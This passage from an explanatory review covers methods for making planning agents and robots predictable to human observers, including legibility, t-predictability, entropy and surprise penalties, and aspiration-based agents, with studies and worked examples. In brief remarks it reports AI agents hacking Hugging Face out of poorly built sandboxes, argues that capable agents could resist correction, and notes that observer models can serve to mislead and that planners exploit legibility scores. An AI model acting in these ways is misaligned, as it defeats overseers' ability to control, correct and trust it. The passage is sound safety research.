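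LeCun attributes recent failures to poor engineering. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July "totally preventable", and said that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes were badly designed. He said in Seoul on 12 October that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

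OpenAI's agents don't use LeCun's architecture, so the incidents don't show whether hard-wired guardrails would have prevented them. But an agent that does exactly what people ask can still cause harm if they leave something out of the request, and this applies to a planner with a fixed cost function as much as to a language model. LeCun expects engineers to find such omissions by testing and then correct them. Maier and colleagues reply, in effect, that a sufficiently capable agent would resist correction, so the first serious failure could be irreversible. Trial and error therefore has to happen in a sandbox that the agent can't escape, and the agent has to behave there as it would outside.

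## Building planners that are easier to predict

Guardrails limit what a planner may do. Designers can also change what it optimises so that people can more easily predict what it will do next. The lowest-cost plan can be hard to predict, because many other plans may cost almost as little or because its first steps may suit several goals equally well. Making a planner easier to predict therefore usually raises the cost of its plans.

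### Expected motion and revealing motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion *predictable* if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning*, trace predictability to inferring the motion from the goal, and legibility to inferring the goal from the motion.

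When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two standing side by side, someone who knows the goal will expect it to move in a straight line, since that is the shortest path. But for most of the way, the arm could equally be heading for the left-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the right first, onlookers can soon tell which cup it is reaching for, but someone who already knew will wonder why it took a detour. Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported their model's prediction that moving as people expect can conflict with making the goal clear.

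Their measure of legibility averages the probability that an observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(true goal | motion up to time t) / Σ f(t)

Suppose we check at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The straight path scores 0.60 if the probabilities for the right-hand cup are 50%, 60% and 90%. The curved path scores 0.87 if they are 80%, 90% and 100%.

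Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far the motion could stray from what an observer would expect. Within that limit, their method made the goal significantly clearer to novice users. Beyond it, the motion confused them, and they became less confident about what the robot intended.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a robot policy with an adjustable legibility setting. A setting of 1 makes the arm's goal as clear as possible, 0 makes its motion predictable, and −1 keeps its goal ambiguous. In simulated reaching tasks, measured legibility rose smoothly with the setting, and the arm always reached its target at the most legible setting. The study calculated legibility with a formula and did not test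 it with people. Ambiguous motion could be useful against an opponent. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, point out that research on hiding an agent's intentions studies the same problem with the opposite aim. An agent that can model its observers well enough to inform them can probably also use that model to mislead them.

### An opening that gives away the rest

Sometimes the observer knows the goal but not how the agent will reach it. If a household robot picks up a knife, legible behaviour tells you that it is going to slice the vegetables, but you may also want to know which vegetable comes first. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan *t-predictable* if an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. They assume that the observer expects low-cost plans,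 in line with the Boltzmann model. The t-predictability of a plan is then

exp(−β · cost of the rest of the plan) / Σ exp(−β · cost of each possible way to finish)

and the planner picks the plan with the highest value.

In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5. Target 4 is then an obvious next stop, but the robot could visit targets 1, 2 and 3 in several orders at a similar cost. If it begins at target 1 instead, an observer can be fairly sure it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order.

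Suppose a delivery robot has several parcels to deliver. If it starts north, the first leg costs 2, and it can finish in two ways that cost 8 each. If it starts south, the first leg costs 4, and the two ways to finish cost 8 and 12. Going north gives the lowest total cost, 10, but an observer who has seen the robot go north has only a 50% chance of guessing how it will finish. At β = 1, an observer who has seen it go south can be 98% sure that it will finish in the way that costs 8. A planner with t = 1 therefore goes south, at a total cost of 12.

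However, this plan is a poor choice if the observer has to predict the whole route in advance. Before the robot moves, the observer gives it a probability of only 6%, compared with 47% for each of the northern plans. The formula also leaves out the cost of the first t actions, so the planner would still go south if the first leg south cost 40 instead of 4.

Fisac and colleagues suspect that a weighted combination of different values of t would work best in practice. In this example, averaging the scores for t = 0 and t = 1 still sends the robot south when that leg costs 4, but north when it costs 40.

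The same reasoning favours narrow passages. Suppose straying x metres from the best line adds 0.5x² to the cost in a wide passage and 50x² in a narrow one. At β = 1, the observer's forecast of the robot's sideways position has a standard deviation of 1 metre in the wide passage and 10 centimetres in the narrow one. A planner designed to make the rest of its path easy to predict will choose the narrow passage, even if the wide one is slightly shorter.

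### How people responded

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea online with 200 participants, after excluding 42 who failed attention checks. Each participant watched three robots, which planned for t = 0, 1 and 2, on 15 layouts with five or six targets. The robot visited zero, one or two targets and paused, and the participant clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected.

People predicted best when the number of targets they had seen matched the t that the robot had planned for, although after two targets their accuracy did not differ significantly between the robots with t = 1 and t = 2. The model's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual accuracy, which is good evidence that the Boltzmann model describes what people expect on simple maps. The improvement would probably be smaller on typical layouts, because the researchers picked layouts where the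 theory predicted a large benefit.

Participants didn't always like the robot they could predict best. Some who had seen two targets called the t = 2 robot misleading or complained about its "weird starting points". One person who had seen fewer wrote that it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Chakraborti and colleagues use the word *explicability* for how closely a plan matches what the observer expects. A plan's opening can be inexplicable even if it makes the rest of the plan obvious.

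In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that drove to five power sources in turn. Each participant steered a smaller robot and had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot arrived. Participants succeeded more often when the larger robot planned for t = 1 than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the t = 1 robot. The layouts were more balanced than in the first study and included some where online participants had predicted the shortest route better. In both studies the robots were explicit planners and the cost of a plan was its length, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a trained agent with an unknown objective.

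### Legible plans from ordinary planners

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) shows how to add legibility to an existing planner. The planner produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. A goal-recognition program then estimates how clearly each step of each plan points to that goal rather than to three others. The agent picks the plan with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for the plan's cost. Persiani and Hellström tested this on ten problems in each of nine planning domains. The figures below, for five of the domains, are multiples of the values for the lowest-cost plan.

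| Domain | Legibility, no cost penalty | Cost, no cost penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Cost, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |

In the campus domain, the agent can make its goal about a third clearer by increasing plan cost by 10%, but in the intrusion domain this makes the goal no clearer. The very long plans for logistics and blocks contain loops of actions that keep signalling the goal without bringing the agent closer to it. The planner can exploit legibility, like any other flawed measure, when there is no penalty on cost.

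The agent also needs a model of what the observer knows. In one example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander watches its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map doesn't show. It plans a route that looks clear on the commander's map, even though the route crosses some of those obstacles. If the robot is wrong about what the commander can see, its detour could make the commander think it is heading for the wrong room. Persiani and Hellström simulated observers who missed parts of the plan. When these observers missed 80% of the details, the gain in the logistics domain fell from 3.08 to 1.15. The tests used explicit planners and simulated observers, and the researchers leave to future work whether people would agree with the scores.

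### Penalising randomness

Trained agents often have no separate plan to adjust, but designers can change the objective that they learn from. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to minimise

expected total cost + k · h

where h is the *entropy rate*, the average uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the current one. Entropy regularisation rewards an agent for random choices, whereas this objective penalises it for ending up in states that are hard to foresee.

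Suppose the northern road costs 6 and the southern road costs 7. Traffic on the northern road pushes the delivery robot into one of two lanes at random at every step, which gives an entropy rate of 1 bit. The southern road is always empty, so its entropy rate is 0. With k = 2, the northern road scores 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 and the southern road scores 7, so the robot goes south.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method on learned agents in simulated walking and driving tasks. On a crowded highway, agents with a small penalty drove about 9% slower than agents trained in the standard way and stopped overtaking. They earned less reward per step, but their total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.1 because their episodes lasted longer. On a roundabout, they kept a constant high speed to get through as fast as possible, because the roundabout was the hardest part to predict, but this might not help a driver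 waiting to enter.

The agent has to learn a model of how its surroundings respond, because the penalty depends on that model's uncertainty. Training several models at once is difficult, and the researchers acknowledge that avoiding uncertain situations can prevent an agent from learning the best behaviour.

No people tried to predict these agents, and a low entropy rate guarantees only that an agent is predictable to an observer who already knows its policy, perhaps from watching many trips. If there is no randomness in what actions do, any agent that always makes the same choice in the same state has an entropy rate of zero, however strange its route. The penalty would therefore not help a newcomer predict an ordinary cost-minimising planner on a map without randomness.

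### Penalising surprise

Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, compare the agent's plan with what others expect. Robots in traffic commonly use a prediction model to guess where others will go. Here the robot also applies the model to itself and minimises

cost of the plan + λ · Σ γ^t · KL(planned position, predicted position)

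The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the plan matches the prediction and grows as the plan moves away from it. The discount γ makes surprises in the near future count for more, because others will update their predictions as they watch. The weight λ sets how much cost the robot will accept to avoid surprising them.

Too large a weight λ can stop the robot from reaching its goal. In one test, the robot's goal was B, but the observer began with a 70% belief that it was going to A. With a high λ, the robot moved in a way that reinforced this mistaken belief. Each step made going to B more surprising, and the robot never got there.

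The penalty helps most when robots have to settle on one of several equally good arrangements, such as who goes first. When two simulated cars had to merge into one lane, they got stuck in 73% of runs without the penalty and in none with it. At a T-junction, the share fell from 30% to zero. The prediction model served as a convention for who should give way, and the merging car learned to do so without being programmed to.

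Chiva Gil and colleagues also placed a simulated car among recordings of human drivers. Across four scenarios, the car collided in 27% to 87% of runs without the penalty and in none with a moderate one. The researchers attribute this to the car driving more like a person, which kept it in familiar situations where its prediction model forecast the other drivers more accurately. Being easier for the other drivers to predict didn't make the car safer, because the recorded drivers couldn't react to it. The car also made less progress in two of the four scenarios. With a higher penalty weight, it covered half the original distance in one of them and still collided in 23% of runs.

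The method requires a good approximation of what others expect, which is easiest to get if everyone uses the same prediction model. That is feasible in a warehouse with one operator, but car makers would have to agree on a standard. The driving tests used learned prediction models, but the planner was an ordinary search, so the tests don't show how a learned policy would respond to the penalty.

### Aiming for a range instead of a minimum

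An agent could also aim for a target instead of minimising a cost. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project, designs agents with *aspirations*, which are targets such as "keep the expected total at 7" or "keep it between 6 and 8". The main purpose is safety, since an agent that doesn't push any measure to its limit has less reason to take extreme actions.

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected total that it could achieve from each state. If the target lies between them, the agent can meet it in expectation. At each step, it picks one action with an expected total at or below the target and one with an expected total at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target. It then sets a new target for the next state. Suppose the robot's two roads cost 6 and 10 and its target is 7. It takes the first road with probability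 3/4, because 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7. SatisfIA proves that the expected total will match the target if the agent's world model is correct.

An observer who knows the target can therefore predict the average cost over many trips, but no single trip has a cost of 7. With a range of 6 to 8, the observer knows even less about the route, because any probability from 1/2 to 1 of taking the first road keeps the average within the range. The variation doesn't necessarily average out over longer tasks. In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days and has a target of one. It tosses a coin each day, so half the time it ends up with none or two.

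Many policies can meet the same target, so a planner needs further rules to choose among them. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. One rule intended to avoid extreme actions made it pick the maximum on the first two days, while a similar rule made it do nothing for the first four. An observer who knew only the target couldn't have predicted when the agent would start picking.

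The SatisfIA team keeps some randomness in the agent's choices because many members think it increases safety. This makes individual moves harder to predict, and the agent's choices can have a higher cost than the minimum. SatisfIA has not shown that the approach works for learned agents. The project began with reinforcement learning, ran into problems with the learning algorithms, and switched to a hard-coded planner with a given world model. As of spring 2024, it had tried its designs only in simple test environments.

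### Finding out what people expect

Most of these methods need a model of the observer, the simplest being that people expect the robot to minimise a cost they share with it. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, consider this too restrictive, because people can rarely state what they expect as a cost function and don't repeat the robot's calculation in their heads. The paper proposes asking people to demonstrate the motion they would choose or approve of, and fitting a probability distribution to the demonstrations. The more likely a robot's motion is under this distribution, the more predictable it is.

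People's corrections can improve the estimate. Suppose 70% of residents who demonstrate a delivery keep to the path and 30% cut across the lawn. When the robot drives itself, residents let it carry on 90% of the time on the path but only 30% of the time on the lawn. Multiplying the two percentages for each route, then rescaling the products to sum to 100%, raises the estimate for the path from 70% to 88%. This method doesn't require knowing the robot's cost function, so it could work for learned policies as well as explicit planners. But the result depends on whom the designers ask, because residents of another street might expect something different.

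Pagliarani and colleagues offer a framework and report no experiments. They recommend making a robot's motion more predictable when the robot is less certain about the people around it, and giving it simple, recognisable fallback behaviour for conditions its designers haven't tested. For learned policies, they want designers to test what happens when sensors fail or people move ambiguously, because the policy may then change its behaviour abruptly. They also want evaluations to report rare and extreme behaviour. A robot with a high average score for predictability can still lunge at someone once, and that person may reasonably give the lunge more weight than all the ordinary trips.
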